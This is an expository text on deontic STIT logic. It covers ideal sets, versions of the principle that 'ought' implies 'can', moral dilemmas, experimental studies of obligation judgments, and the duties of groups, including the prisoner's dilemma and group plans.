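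This holds in every state, although s may vary between states. So each ideal cell of i strongly dominates each of i's other cells, and no cell strongly dominates an ideal one. The optimal choices are exactly the ideal cells. There is at least one ideal cell, and the union of the ideal cells is I_i. The argument relies on independence, which ensures that each of i's cells contains a world in every state.

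Van Berkel and Lyon's proof does not specify the values. It uses any assignment that meets three criteria:

- Within a state for i, worlds that are ideal for i are worth at least as much as worlds that are not.
- At a given moment, worlds that are ideal for every agent are worth more than all others.
- Within a state for i, all worlds that are ideal for i have the same value.

Counting agents meets all three conditions. So does the two-valued assignment from the previous section, which gives 1 to the worlds that are ideal for everyone and 0 to the rest. A suitable assignment therefore always exists when the number of agents is finite.

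These numbers measure only how many people keep the law, not how good the outcomes are. In the cyclists' table, w4 is safe and has value 0, while the two collisions have value 1.

Murakami reported that the axioms stay the same when each agent has separate values. For models with finitely many agents and choices, counting also explains why. The choices that are optimal under an agent's own values form that agent's ideal set, and the number of ideal sets containing a history becomes its value for all agents. These shared values give every agent the same duties as the separate values did.

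### Choices that keep getting better

The union of optimal choices is not useful for defining obligation when no choice is optimal. In Murakami's example, an agent picks a number and a larger number is always better, so there is no best choice. Let p_m be the sentence "the number is greater than m". Under Horty's general definition, the agent ought to see to p_m for every m.

The agent can fulfil any finite set of these duties. For example, an agent who ought to pick a number greater than 2, greater than 10 and greater than 1,000 can pick 1,001. But the agent can't fulfil all the duties at once, because picking any number n violates the duty to pick a number greater than n.

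No ideal set gives the agent the same duties as the model with values. For every m, p_m would have to be true throughout such a set. No number is greater than every number, so the set would be empty, which the second condition forbids. Even without that condition, the empty set would not work. Everything is true throughout an empty set, so the agent would have a duty to see to a contradiction, and the model with values contains no such duty.

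The two kinds of model still have the same valid formulas, because validity concerns one formula at a time and each formula mentions only finitely many atoms. Van Berkel and Lyon use the axioms for this part of the proof. Every formula valid in models with ideal sets is derivable from the axioms. The axioms, and therefore all formulas derivable from them, are also valid in models with values, including those with infinitely many choices.

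We can find an ideal set that gives the agent the right duties if we enlarge the model. We add one world as a separate choice, make every p_m true there, and let it be the only ideal world. A formula whose only atoms are p₂, p₁₀ and p₁,₀₀₀ has the same truth value at this world as at the number 1,001. Every formula built from the atoms p_m likewise has the same truth value at the new world as at some number, so adding the world doesn't change the truth value of any such formula at the original worlds. If the language also has an atom for "the number is even", we need two new ideal worlds, one where it is true and one where it is false, because the agent has no duty to choose an even number and no duty to choose an odd one.

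The enlarged model makes the same formulas true, but the agent now has a best choice. In any model with ideal sets, an agent can fulfil every duty by choosing an ideal cell, whereas the agent in Murakami's example violates infinitely many duties whatever they choose.

This verdict on the example isn't obviously right, since one might think that the agent does nothing wrong by picking a large enough number. Ideal sets can represent this view. The set of all numbers above 1,000 meets the three conditions, and it gives the agent a duty to exceed 1,000 but no duty to exceed 5,000.

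### What the values were for

Van Berkel and Lyon left out values partly because moral problems are often hard to quantify, and partly because each way of assigning values creates its own puzzles. The cyclists illustrate the first reason. We can find numbers that produce the duty to keep left, but we have to know the duty before we can choose them, so it is simpler to start from the law.

Leaving values out also makes the logic acceptable to people who disagree about how to evaluate choices. Suppose that, under some theory, at least one of each agent's finitely many choices is best, and the same choices are best at every world of the moment. The union of an agent's best choices then meets all three conditions, so all the theorems hold. The pessimistic ranking, which compares choices by their worst outcomes, is such a theory. It makes staying at home the only ideal choice for the driver who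 might meet someone running a red light, whereas under dominance both choices are ideal. The logic is the same under both rankings, so it can't settle whether the driver should go.

A single ideal set for each agent cannot represent every theory of obligation. Under Horty's orthodox definition, the evaluation of a choice depends on what the other agents actually do, so an agent's duties can differ between worlds of the same moment. This conflicts with ◇⊗_iφ → □⊗_iφ.

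The main cost of ideal sets is that they don't distinguish degrees of wrongness. A world is either ideal for an agent or not, while real-number values, as Murakami notes, can also represent what is second or third best. The party shows the difference. Rick and Morty each ought to bring wine. If we replace the original values with ideal sets and then count agents, we get this table:

| | Morty: wine | Morty: beer | Morty: nothing |
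|---|---|---|---|
| **Rick: wine** | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| **Rick: snacks** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Rick: nothing** | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Both still have a duty to bring wine. In the original table, bringing snacks was better for Rick than bringing nothing, because snacks were enough if Morty brought beer, but in the new table those two rows are identical. No formula of the present language changes its truth value, since none can express that one violation is worse than another. Adding an operator for what Rick ought to do if he doesn't bring wine would require the information that the ideal sets left out.

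Values also give a reason for a duty. Rick ought to bring wine because it makes the party a success even if Morty brings nothing. An ideal set records that wine is the right choice but leaves out the reason, which matters when circumstances change. If the shop runs out of wine, Rick can bring only snacks or nothing. Under the original values, bringing snacks dominates bringing nothing, so Rick now ought to bring snacks. With ideal sets, deleting the wine row leaves Rick's set empty, and the modeller has to decide what his new duty is.

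## Does a duty imply that the agent can fulfil it?

The standard conditions on ideal sets make ⊗_iφ → ◇[i]φ valid, so an agent has only duties that one of its choices would fulfil. This is a version of the principle that "ought" implies "can", which philosophers usually credit to Kant. Philosophers disagree about what "can" means, so the principle has other versions. Van Berkel and Lyon collected ten versions and weakened the logic enough to distinguish them. In the weakened logic, ⊗_iφ means only "it ought to be the case for agent i that φ".

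| What a duty implies | Formula |
|---|---|
| Logical possibility | ⊗_iφ → ¬⊗_i¬φ |
| Actual possibility | ⊗_iφ → ◇φ |
| Ability | ⊗_iφ → ◇[i]φ |
| Violability | ⊗_iφ → ◇¬φ |
| Refrainability | ⊗_iφ → ◇[i]¬[i]φ |
| Opportunity | ⊗_iφ → (◇φ ∧ ◇¬φ) |
| Ability and opportunity | ⊗_iφ → (◇[i]φ ∧ ◇φ ∧ ◇¬φ) |
| Control | ⊗_iφ → (◇[i]φ ∧ ◇[i]¬φ) |
| Normative possibility | ⊗_iφ → ⊗_i◇φ |
| Normative ability | ⊗_iφ → ⊗_i◇[i]φ |

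Suppose it ought to be the case for Ann that the office window is open. Logical possibility requires only that her duties be consistent, so it can't also be her duty that the window is shut. Actual possibility requires that the window can open now, no matter who would open it, so she has no such duty if it has jammed. Van Berkel and Lyon think both versions are too weak, since a lunar eclipse is possible in both senses but is nobody's duty.

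Ability depends on the choices available to Ann. If she is tied to a chair, none of her choices guarantees that the window is open, even if Ben could open it.

Violability requires that the window could also be shut, perhaps because of a gust of wind. Refrainability requires that Ann could refrain from seeing to it that the window is open. Opportunity combines violability with actual possibility, and the next version in the table adds ability.

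Control requires Ann to be able to guarantee either result. She lacks control if Ben can open the window whatever she does.

The normative versions are weaker. They allow Ann to have the duty while she is tied up, but then it ought to be the case that the window can open, or that she is able to open it.

### Ideal worlds that are out of reach

In van Berkel and Lyon's basic frames, an agent's ideal worlds may lie outside the present moment. Every world of a moment has the same ideal worlds, which is condition D1. Four more conditions are optional. D2, D3 and D4 are the three standard conditions on ideal sets, and D5 is new:

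- **D2.** There is at least one ideal world.
- **D3.** Every ideal world belongs to the present moment.
- **D4.** If a world is ideal for i, so is every other world in the same choice cell of i.
- **D5.** At least one choice cell of i, at this moment or another, contains only ideal worlds.

*I Ought, Therefore I Can* (Vranas 2007) discusses a debtor who must repay a loan by 9 a.m. but loses the money to a robber at 8:50. Let r be "the debtor repays the loan by 9". At 8:57, r is false at every world of the moment. The basic frames still allow the ideal worlds to be worlds of another moment, where r is true. Then ⊗_debtor r and □¬r are both true, so the debtor ought to do something impossible. Normative possibility is the only formula in the table that is valid in all these frames. If r is true at an ideal world, ◇r is true there too, so repayment ought to be possible.

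Adding D2 makes logical possibility valid. Without D2 the ideal set may be empty, and then φ and ¬φ are both obligatory. The debtor still has the duty under D2, because D2 doesn't restrict where the ideal worlds are.

D3 rules out that duty. Together with D2, it guarantees that some ideal world can still come about, so whatever ought to be the case is possible. A weaker condition, that at least one ideal world belongs to the moment, would be enough. Because D3 requires all of them to, it also makes □φ → ⊗_iφ valid. This brings back the result McNamara objected to, that children ought to starve if it is settled that they will.

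D3 is also why a model needs only one moment. Without it, deleting every other moment from the debtor's model would empty the ideal set and make everything obligatory. If only some of the ideal worlds lay at other moments, deleting them could create new duties, because φ would have to be true in fewer worlds. A single-moment model therefore can't represent a duty to do what is no longer possible.

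To show that a duty implies ability, we also need D5. With only D2 and D3, John's ideal set could contain only the world where he and Paul make up. It would then be John's duty that they make up, although he can't guarantee it. D5 requires the ideal set to include a whole cell, and D3 places that cell at the present moment. If φ is true throughout the ideal set, it is true throughout this cell, so ◇[i]φ is true.

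D4 makes normative ability valid. If φ is true throughout the ideal set, D4 ensures that [i]φ is also true throughout it, and [i]φ implies ◇[i]φ. D4 also restores the reading "i ought to see to it that φ". D2 and D4 together imply D5, which is weaker because it allows the ideal set to contain one whole cell and only part of another.

### Which versions imply which

Ability implies actual possibility, because whatever an agent sees to is true. Actual possibility implies logical possibility, because if φ and ¬φ were both obligatory, φ ∧ ¬φ would be too, which isn't possible. Van Berkel and Lyon call this kind of result an endorsement principle, since anyone who accepts one version must also accept the versions it implies. The converses fail, as the debtor's duty is logically but not actually possible, and John's is actually possible but beyond his ability.

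Logical possibility and normative ability are independent. To see that logical possibility doesn't imply normative ability, suppose that Larry has a lottery ticket and the draw is about to happen. He can no longer affect it, so the moment has two worlds in a single choice cell. Let p be "Larry wins".

| World | p | Ideal for Larry | [Larry]p |
|---|---|---|---|
| v | true | yes | false |
| z | false | no | false |

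There is an ideal world, so D2 holds and logical possibility is valid here. Since p is true at v, the only ideal world, ⊗_Larry p is true. But [Larry]p is false at both worlds, because Larry's cell contains z, where p is false. So ◇[Larry]p is false at v, and ⊗_Larry ◇[Larry]p is false. It ought to be the case for Larry that he wins, but not that he is able to guarantee it. Van Berkel and Lyon's countermodel has four worlds, but two are enough.

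Conversely, normative ability does not imply logical possibility. A model with one world and no ideal worlds is a counterexample. D4 holds trivially. Every formula of the form ⊗_iφ is true, including ⊗_i◇[i]φ, so normative ability is valid. But ⊗_ip and ⊗_i¬p are both true, so logical possibility fails.

Van Berkel and Lyon also describe normative ability as independent of ability. This is true of the two formulas, but not of the logic they use for ability, which has D3 and D5. In that logic, all the ideal worlds belong to the present moment. If ◇[i]φ is true at that moment, it is true at every ideal world, so ⊗_i◇[i]φ follows. To make the two independent, we have to give up D3 and require only that one of i's present cells be wholly ideal. Other ideal worlds can then lie at a moment where i lacks the ability.

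### Duties that can be broken

The versions that require a duty to be violable would make the logic inconsistent. Since ⊗_i is a normal operator, every tautology is obligatory, so adding ⊗_iφ → ◇¬φ would imply that tautologies could be false. Refrainability, opportunity, control, and the combination of ability and opportunity would cause the same inconsistency, because each implies violability.

Van Berkel and Lyon therefore restrict these five versions to deliberative obligations. Four of them use the deliberative obligation from the previous section, ⊗_iφ ∧ ◇¬φ, which they write ⊗ᵈ_iφ. The fifth, Control, requires a stronger kind, ⊗ᶜ_iφ, defined as ⊗_iφ ∧ ◇[i]¬φ, where the agent can also guarantee that the duty goes unfulfilled. In the door example, a duty to see to it that the door will be shut is deliberative only in the weaker sense, because i has no choice that guarantees an open door.

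| Version | Restricted formula | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Violability | ⊗ᵈ_iφ → ◇¬φ | none |
| Refrainability | ⊗ᵈ_iφ → ◇[i]¬[i]φ | none |
| Opportunity | ⊗ᵈ_iφ → (◇φ ∧ ◇¬φ) | D2, D3 |
| Ability and opportunity | ⊗ᵈ_iφ → (◇[i]φ ∧ ◇φ ∧ ◇¬φ) | D3, D5 |
| Control | ⊗ᶜ_iφ → (◇[i]φ ∧ ◇[i]¬φ) | D3, D5 |

Van Berkel and Lyon concede that this solution "may be considered *ad hoc*". The restricted form of violability is true by definition, since ◇¬φ is part of what ⊗ᵈ_iφ means. Someone who holds that every duty can be broken wants to rule out unbreakable duties, but the restricted formula merely does not apply to them.

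Van Berkel later solved the problem by making ⊗_i non-normal. Each world has a list of sets of worlds for each agent i, and ⊗_iφ is true at a world if the set of worlds where φ is true is on i's list there. A tautology is obligatory only if the set of all worlds is on the list, so we can leave that set off. All ten versions can then serve as axioms without restriction, and van Berkel proved completeness for each resulting logic. Logical possibility becomes ⊗_iφ → ¬⊗_i⊥, where ⊥ is a contradiction.

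In the following diagram, each version implies those below it that a line connects to it:

```
                   control
                      |
           ability and opportunity
              /               \
         ability           opportunity
              \            /         \
         actual possibility      violability =
                  |              refrainability
         logical possibility
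```

Violability and refrainability are equivalent. If φ is false at some world, the agent doesn't see to φ there, and by S5 the agent sees to it that he or she doesn't, which is what refraining means in STIT logic. Conversely, if an agent doesn't see to φ, then φ is false at some world in the cell the agent has chosen.

The normative versions are missing from the diagram because they neither imply nor follow from any of the others. They don't imply each other either, although with a normal operator, normative ability implies normative possibility.

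Van Berkel also considers adding ⊗_iφ → ⊗_i[i]φ, which makes every duty a duty to see to something. The distinction between ability and actual possibility then disappears, leaving at most six distinct versions. This explains why the differences between versions are hard to notice in the usual deontic STIT logic.

It is doubtful whether duties must be violable. In *Determinism, "Ought" Implies "Can" and Moral Obligation*, Elzein discusses Ishtiyaque Haji's argument that determinism would undermine moral duty. The argument relies on the premise that "ought" implies "able not to", which Elzein finds little reason to accept. At a moment with only one world, everything true is settled, so an agent has no duties if duties must be possible both to fulfil and to violate. If duties need only be within the agent's ability, the agent can still have them, but only ones that he or she fulfils.

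### Moral dilemmas

In 1962 the philosopher E. J. Lemmon argued that moral dilemmas refute the principle that "ought" implies "can". Suppose you have promised one friend to go to a party and another friend to stay away. Let a be "you attend". Lemmon's argument, as van Berkel reconstructs it, is:

1. You ought to attend and you ought not to: ⊗_ia and ⊗_i¬a.
2. Duties add up, so ⊗_i(a ∧ ¬a).
3. If "ought" implies "can", then ◇(a ∧ ¬a), which is false.

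Lemmon accepts that the dilemma is real and gives up the principle used in step 3. Van Berkel rejects step 2 instead. Each of the two duties is possible, and you can guarantee either that you fulfil it or that you don't, so each satisfies even the control version. Only their combination is impossible. A non-normal logic can include both duties on your list without including the contradiction.

The usual deontic STIT logic doesn't have this option. The proposition *a* would have to be both true and false in every world in your ideal set, so the set would have to be empty, which D2 forbids. A modeller must therefore decide which promise matters more before writing down the ideal worlds.

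Giving up step 2 entirely has a cost, because duties usually do add up. If you ought to bring a cake and ought to arrive by eight, you ought to do both. Van Berkel therefore proposes a restricted rule that lets two duties combine if they can be fulfilled together:

(◇(φ ∧ ψ) ∧ ⊗_iφ ∧ ⊗_iψ) → ⊗_i(φ ∧ ψ)

Lemmon might reply that the restriction assumes what is in dispute, since the obvious reason for excluding impossible combinations is that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Van Berkel separately proposes a rule that a duty extends to whatever its fulfilment settles, unless that was settled already: (□(φ → ψ) ∧ ¬□ψ ∧ ⊗_iφ) → ⊗_iψ. If we adopt this rule as well as the restricted one, a dilemma produces absurd duties. Let h be "you wear a hat", and suppose that you can wear one or not, wherever you go.

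1. From ⊗_ia, the second rule gives ⊗_i(a ∨ h).
2. You can stay away and wear a hat, so the first rule combines this with ⊗_i¬a to give ⊗_i((a ∨ h) ∧ ¬a), which is equivalent to ⊗_i(h ∧ ¬a).
3. The second rule then gives ⊗_ih.

The same steps with ¬h in place of h give you a duty not to wear a hat. A logic that allows dilemmas must therefore weaken at least one of these rules further.

### Does a duty end when the ability does?

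Vranas defends the principle that agents have an obligation at a given time only if they have the ability and the opportunity, at that time, to fulfil it. Van Berkel and Lyon connect this principle with their own version, "ability and opportunity", but the two match only roughly. For Vranas, you may be able to beat a chess player who usually beats you, whereas their formula ◇[i]φ requires a choice that guarantees you will win. Vranas also requires know-how, which the formula does not include.

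The argument for the principle has three premises. An obligation to do something implies a reason to do it. A reason for action is a reason for a potential action. An action is potential for an agent only if the agent has the ability and opportunity to perform it. Vranas makes the third premise true by definition, so the argument depends mostly on the second, which Vranas admits may be more controversial than the conclusion. Anyone who thinks that the debtor still has a reason to repay on time will reject the second premise.

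The debtor is blameless, but people in other cases are not. A student who promised to hand in a paper by 9 a.m. went to the cinema the night before and hasn't started writing at 8:57. A man who has promised to marry a woman in Boston at 9 boards a plane to Seattle at 8:30. If their duties lapse, it seems people can escape a duty by making themselves unable to fulfil it.

Vranas replies that the old duty gives way to new ones, such as apologising to the woman or repaying the loan as soon as possible. Both sides should agree that the old duty ends, since nobody at 9:01 has a duty to hand in a paper by 9. They disagree about whether it ends at the deadline or when the agent becomes unable to meet it. Even if the duty ends before the deadline, that doesn't excuse the student for going to the cinema, because the student could still have written the paper when they went.

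Vranas's best case for the earlier ending involves a rare book that you must return to a friend by 9 but have left in a distant country. At 8:30 you get the chance to buy the only other copy, which would suit your friend almost as well. You ought to buy it and hand it over by 9. If the first duty still existed, you would have to give your friend both copies by 9, and it seems clear that you don't have to. An opponent could answer that the second duty only makes up for not fulfilling the first. Vranas claims only that the example shifts the burden of proof, not that it settles every case.

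The principle doesn't apply to some "oughts" because they don't ascribe a duty to do anything. You can't make yourself feel grateful at once, yet people may say that you ought to. Vranas suggests they may mean that you should act gratefully and cultivate the feeling, or that gratitude would be fitting.

### Experiments on broken promises

*Blame, not ability, impacts moral "ought" judgments for impossible actions* (Chituc, Henne and colleagues, 2016) tested whether ordinary people accept the principle that "ought" implies "can". The Duke Chronicle's *Researchers question Kant's 'ought implies can' principle* (2016) reported that 79 people took part in an online survey. *An Empirical Refutation of 'Ought' Implies 'Can'* (Henne, Chituc and colleagues, 2016) describes the design.

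In the first experiment, Adams has promised to meet Brown for lunch at noon, half an hour's drive away. In one story, Adams leaves at 11:30 and the car breaks down at 11:45. In the other, Adams decides to skip the lunch and is still at home at 11:45. Participants read both stories in random order and rated, from −50 to 50, whether at 11:45 Adams still ought to meet Brown at noon. In the breakdown story 68% denied it, while 60% agreed when Adams had stayed at home on purpose. One participant wrote, "Adams won't be ABLE to but he still OUGHT to".

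In the second experiment, judgments about what an agent ought to do correlated with judgments of blame but not with judgments of ability. In the third, blame had the same effect on judgments about moral duties, but not on judgments about what people ought to do to satisfy their own desires.

Henne and colleagues conclude that "ought" doesn't imply "can" by its meaning. If it did, competent speakers who know that Adams can't keep the promise should deny that Adams ought to keep it, just as those who know that Pat isn't male will deny that Pat is a bachelor. Henne and colleagues also cite a 2015 study by Wesley Buckwalter and John Turri, in which 80% of participants said that a man was obliged to fetch a friend from the airport although he was physically unable to.

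These results are mixed. Chituc and colleagues found that most people no longer say the agent "ought" to act when the agent isn't to blame, while Buckwalter and Turri found that most people still attribute an obligation to an agent who is physically unable to fulfil it. This may be because Buckwalter and Turri asked whether the man was "obligated", which people may take to mean that he is still bound by a promise. Other experimenters have reported evidence that ordinary people do accept the principle.

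Henne and colleagues report that the results stayed the same after the researchers excluded participants who thought the agent could still perform the act, which counts against the objection that participants misunderstood the stories. Philosophers might also object that they use "ought" in a special sense. Henne and colleagues answer that philosophers usually claim to be describing the ordinary concept, and that a special one would have little bearing on other people's moral problems.

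A stronger reply, from Vranas's 2007 paper, is that a conceptual truth need not be obvious. If so, a 60% majority can't refute a conceptual truth, though it counts against treating the principle as a platitude. The majority may also have used "ought" to blame Adams for staying at home, not to say what Adams should do at 11:45.

Bradley (2024), in *Ought-Implies-Can in Context*, argues that the meaning of "ought" changes with context, which would explain why the principle seems compelling although it is false in many contexts. The optional conditions can represent this difference in meaning. Without D3, ⊗_i can be used to compare the agent's situation with an ideal already out of reach, as people may do when they say that Adams still ought to be at lunch. With D2, D3 and D4, ⊗_i specifies which of the remaining choices Adams ought to make, and meeting Brown at noon is no longer among them.

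## How do the duties of several agents and of groups fit together?

Under the usual conditions on ideal sets, an agent can fulfil all their duties at once by choosing an ideal cell. A short proof shows that one agent's compliance also cannot prevent another's. Suppose agents 1 to n have the ideal sets I₁, …, Iₙ.

1. No ideal set is empty, so for each agent i we can pick a world wᵢ in Iᵢ.
2. Each ideal set consists of whole cells, so i's cell at wᵢ lies inside Iᵢ.
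3. By independence, these n cells share a world v.
4. At v, every agent has chosen an ideal cell, so every agent fulfils all of his or her duties.

The axioms that Lyon and van Berkel use give the same result. Each duty ⊗_iφᵢ implies ◇[i]φᵢ, and the independence axiom combines these abilities:

(⊗₁φ₁ ∧ … ∧ ⊗ₙφₙ) → ◇([1]φ₁ ∧ … ∧ [n]φₙ)

It follows that two agents never have contradictory duties. If Ann ought to see to it that φ, then Ben has no duty to see to it that ¬φ. The agents also don't need to coordinate, because the proof works whichever ideal worlds we pick in its first step.

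The proof fails without independence. In the room with one chair, Ann and Ben might each have a duty to sit, and each could do so, but there is no world where both sit. The proof also requires each ideal set to contain at least one whole cell. Suppose the only ideal world for Jade were w1, where both cyclists keep left, and the only ideal world for Kai were w4, where both keep right. Then no world would be ideal for both. The ideal worlds must also belong to the present moment. Otherwise, as van Berkel and Lyon note, even all the agents acting together may be unable to achieve the ideal.

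### Two people and two buttons

Joint fulfilment doesn't guarantee a good outcome. If the law required Jade to keep left and Kai to keep right, both could obey it, and they would collide. That would be a bad law, but a similar problem arises when duties depend on how good the outcomes are. In an example from the philosopher Donald Regan, Ann and Ben each have a button:

| | Ben pushes | Ben does not push |
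|---|---|---|
| **Ann pushes** | 10 | 0 |
| **Ann does not push** | 0 | 6 |

Ann does better to push if Ben pushes, and better not to push if he doesn't. Neither choice dominates the other, so under the dominance ought she may do either. The same is true of Ben, so both do their duty at all four worlds, including the two worth 0.

If only one of Ann and Ben pushes, something has gone wrong, but neither has violated a duty. A natural response is that the two of them together ought to push. To express this, we need group choices and group duties.

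As in the cyclists' case, the cell of a group G is the intersection of its members' cells:

R_G(w) = ⋂_{i∈G} R_i(w)

[G]φ is true at w when φ is true throughout R_G(w).

A group sees to whatever any of its members sees to, because the group's cell lies inside the member's. This holds even if the other members contribute nothing, so Belnap, Perloff and Xu distinguish a stronger kind of group agency that requires an essential contribution from every member.

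The converse fails, since Jade and Kai can guarantee safety together but not alone. Tamminga and Hindriks (2019), in *The irreducibility of collective obligations*, report that Christopher Kutz found this puzzling. In the sentence "i and j together see to something", "i and j" names a group, so it does not follow that i sees to it and j sees to it. This may seem to follow if the sentence is read as a conjunction of two statements about individuals, since each part of a true conjunction is true.

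Tamminga and Hindriks follow Horty in defining group duties by applying dominance to the choices of a group G as if G were a single agent. A state for G is therefore a combination of choices by all the agents outside G. As before, ⊙[G]φ is true when φ holds throughout every optimal choice. The definition assumes finitely many choices and one scale of values shared by all agents.

Ann and Ben are the only agents, so the only state is W. Their four group choices are worth 10, 0, 0 and 6, and pushing both buttons strongly dominates the rest. Let a be "Ann pushes". Then ⊙[Ann, Ben]a is true and ⊙[Ann]a is false. The pair ought to see to it that Ann pushes, although Ann has no such duty herself.

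An individual can also have a duty that the group lacks. At the party, Rick ought to bring wine, but he and Morty together may bring snacks and beer, which is just as good. The pair controls both choices, so it doesn't have to allow for Morty bringing nothing.

When G includes everyone and each combination of choices leaves exactly one world, G's optimal choices are the best worlds. ⊙[G]φ is then equivalent to Oφ, the impersonal "it ought to be that φ", so what ought to be is what everyone together ought to bring about. The equivalence fails if chance also affects the outcome. In the gambling case, it ought to be that i gambles, but the group consisting only of i has no duty to gamble.

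### Taking the others' choices as given

Horty's orthodox ought compares Ann's choices only in the state Ben actually brings about. Ann ought to push if Ben pushes and ought not to if he doesn't. When only one of them pushes, both now violate a duty, which seems better than saying nobody has done anything wrong.

But if neither pushes, Ann has done the best she can given Ben's choice, and Ben has done the best he can given hers. Both fulfil their orthodox duties and get 6, when they could have had 10. The orthodox ought rules out the outcomes worth 0, but it doesn't rule out missing the best one.

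If a group does as well as it can given what outsiders do, then each member does as well as possible given what everyone else does, because a member who didn't could improve the group's result by switching. Regan made a similar claim about the subgroups of a successful group. Tamminga and Hindriks compare his claim with the formula ⊙[G]φ → ⊙[F]φ, where F is part of G, which they reject because Ann and Ben's situation has the structure of a counterexample. The two claims are compatible, since Regan's is about what the agents actually do, while the formula is about duties that take every state into account.

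Horty uses two drivers to compare the dominance and orthodox oughts. They are heading towards each other on a narrow road, and each can swerve or stay on course. They avoid a collision only if exactly one of them swerves:

| | Driver 2 swerves | Driver 2 stays |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver 1 swerves** | 0 | 1 |
| **Driver 1 stays** | 1 | 0 |

Neither swerving nor staying dominates the other, so under the dominance ought, neither driver has a duty to do either. But the pair ought to see to it that exactly one swerves.

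Suppose both stay and collide. Given that driver 2 stayed, driver 1 ought to have swerved, and vice versa. Yet if both had swerved, they would also have collided, and then each ought to have stayed. The orthodox duties at the first collision are compatible in the sense that both drivers can swerve, but if they do, they reach a world where their duties are different. The proof of joint fulfilment avoids this by assuming that duties are the same at every world of the moment.

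In hindsight it makes sense to say that driver 1 should have swerved. But then whether driver 1 did wrong is partly a matter of luck, since driver 1 could not control or foresee what driver 2 would do. Meder (2018), in *Deontic Agency and Moral Luck*, notes that Horty had already connected the two oughts with moral luck, where people are held responsible for things they did not fully control. Under the dominance ought, whether driver 1 did wrong doesn't depend on driver 2, but only because neither of driver 1's choices counts as wrong, whatever driver 2 does.

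### When groups pull a member in two directions

Two groups with no members in common can't have contradictory duties. By independence, any optimal choice of one group shares a world with any optimal choice of the other. If one group ought to see to φ and the other to ¬φ, both formulas would be true at that world, which is impossible.

The duties of a group and one of its subgroups can't contradict each other either. If F is part of G, it can't be that F ought to see to φ and G ought to see to ¬φ.

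1. Take an optimal choice of G, and let K be F's part in it. If K is optimal for F, then φ and ¬φ are both true there, a contradiction.
2. If K is not optimal, some optimal choice K′ of F strongly dominates it. Replace K by K′ and leave the other members' choices as they were.
3. K′ is at least as good as K whatever people outside F do. The new group choice is therefore at least as good as the old one in every state for G, so it is optimal too.
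4. The new choice guarantees ¬φ because it is optimal for G, and φ because K′ is optimal for F. This is again a contradiction.

That leaves groups that overlap without either containing the other. Tamminga and Hindriks show that these can conflict. In their example someone is drowning far from the shore. Angela and Bob can save the person by swimming out together, or Bob and Charlotte can do it with a motorised dinghy that only Charlotte can operate. We can represent this with 1 for a rescue and 0 for a death:

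| | Bob swims, Charlotte launches | Bob swims, Charlotte stays | Bob boards, Charlotte launches | Bob boards, Charlotte stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Angela swims** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Angela stays** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Angela and Bob can guarantee a rescue only by both swimming, so they ought to see to it that Bob swims. Bob and Charlotte can guarantee one only by using the dinghy, so they ought to see to it that Bob doesn't swim. The three of them together have no duty about whether Bob swims, since either plan works. No group that contains both pairs could have one, because such a duty would contradict the duty of one of the pairs.

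It is unclear what Bob should do. His individual duties don't settle it, because boarding is better if Charlotte launches the dinghy while Angela stays ashore, and swimming is better if Angela swims while Charlotte stays. In this table, though, swimming dominates staying for Angela, and launching dominates staying for Charlotte. If both do their duty, the rescue succeeds whatever Bob does. So a conflict between group duties needn't lead to a bad outcome, just as the lack of conflict between Ann's and Ben's individual duties didn't prevent one.

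### Prisoners with different interests

So far, all agents have ranked the worlds in the same way. Barteld Kooi and Allard Tamminga dropped this assumption in *Moral conflicts between groups of agents* (2008). Their logic has formulas for "in the interest of group F, group G ought to see to it that ...", where G makes the choice and the worlds are ranked by their value for F. A world's value for a group is the average of its values for the group's members.

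They apply the logic to the prisoner's dilemma. Two prisoners can each stay silent or confess. With some illustrative values, prisoner 1's listed first, the table is:

| | Prisoner 2 stays silent | Prisoner 2 confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner 1 stays silent** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Prisoner 1 confesses** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Confessing is better for prisoner 1 whether prisoner 2 stays silent (4 against 3) or confesses (1 against 0), and the same holds for prisoner 2. Judged by their own interests, both therefore ought to confess. They can both fulfil this obligation, as the proof of joint fulfilment implies, but each then gets 1, whereas each would have got 3 if both had stayed silent.

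In the interest of the pair, the four worlds are worth 3, 2, 2 and 1. The pair ought to stay silent. Each prisoner also ought to stay silent, because doing so raises the average by 1 whatever the other does. So prisoner 1 has a duty to confess in one interest and a duty to stay silent in another. Adopting the common interest solves the prisoners' problem, whereas Ann and Ben already shared their values and still had no individual duty to push.

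The averages don't always favour silence. Suppose a prisoner who confesses alone gets 7 instead of 4. The average is then 3 if both stay silent, 3.5 if exactly one confesses and 1 if both confess. So the pair ought to see to it that exactly one of them confesses, which leaves the other with 0. Anyone who finds this unfair will want a different way to combine the members' values, and the logic of group choice doesn't supply one.

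When groups use different values, the earlier result for groups without common members still holds, because its proof doesn't compare their values. The proof for subgroups requires F and G to use the same values, and the result can fail when they don't. In the prisoners' case, for example, prisoner 1 ought to confess in prisoner 1's own interest, but in the pair's interest the pair ought to see to it that prisoner 1 doesn't confess.

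Game theorists call an outcome a Nash equilibrium if no player could do better by changing only their own choice. When each combination of choices leaves only one world, the equilibria are the worlds where all agents fulfil their orthodox duties, meaning that each does something permitted in their own interest, given what the others do. The prisoners have one such world, where both confess. Ann and Ben have two, one where both push and one where neither does.

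If agents share their values, a finite model with one world per combination always has a world with this property, because nobody can improve on a best world. If their values differ, there may be no such world. Suppose two people each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they don't. The loser would always have won by showing the other side, so under the orthodox ought, at least one of them violates a duty at every world. Under the dominance ought, neither has a duty to show a particular side, so neither violates one.

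### Plans

Ann and Ben's duty as a pair doesn't yet give either of them a reason to push alone. In *Collective obligations, group plans and individual actions*, Tamminga and Duijf study groups whose members publicly adopt a plan to coordinate their actions. They work out when such a plan succeeds in coordinating them and how adopting it changes the situation in which the members decide.

Tamminga and Hindriks define a group plan as a non-empty set of the group's optimal choices. A member fulfils a "member obligation" by doing his or her part in one of those choices. If Ann and Ben plan to push both buttons, each has a member obligation to push. Before they made the plan, neither had an individual obligation to push.

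The two kinds of obligation can also conflict. Suppose Angela can save the drowning person by swimming, and Bob can do it alone with a boat. Swimming is Angela's only optimal choice, since it works whether or not Bob goes. If they agree that Bob will take the boat and Angela will stay ashore, she has a member obligation to stay, but her individual obligation to swim remains. Tamminga and Hindriks allow either obligation to outweigh the other, depending on the reasons behind them.

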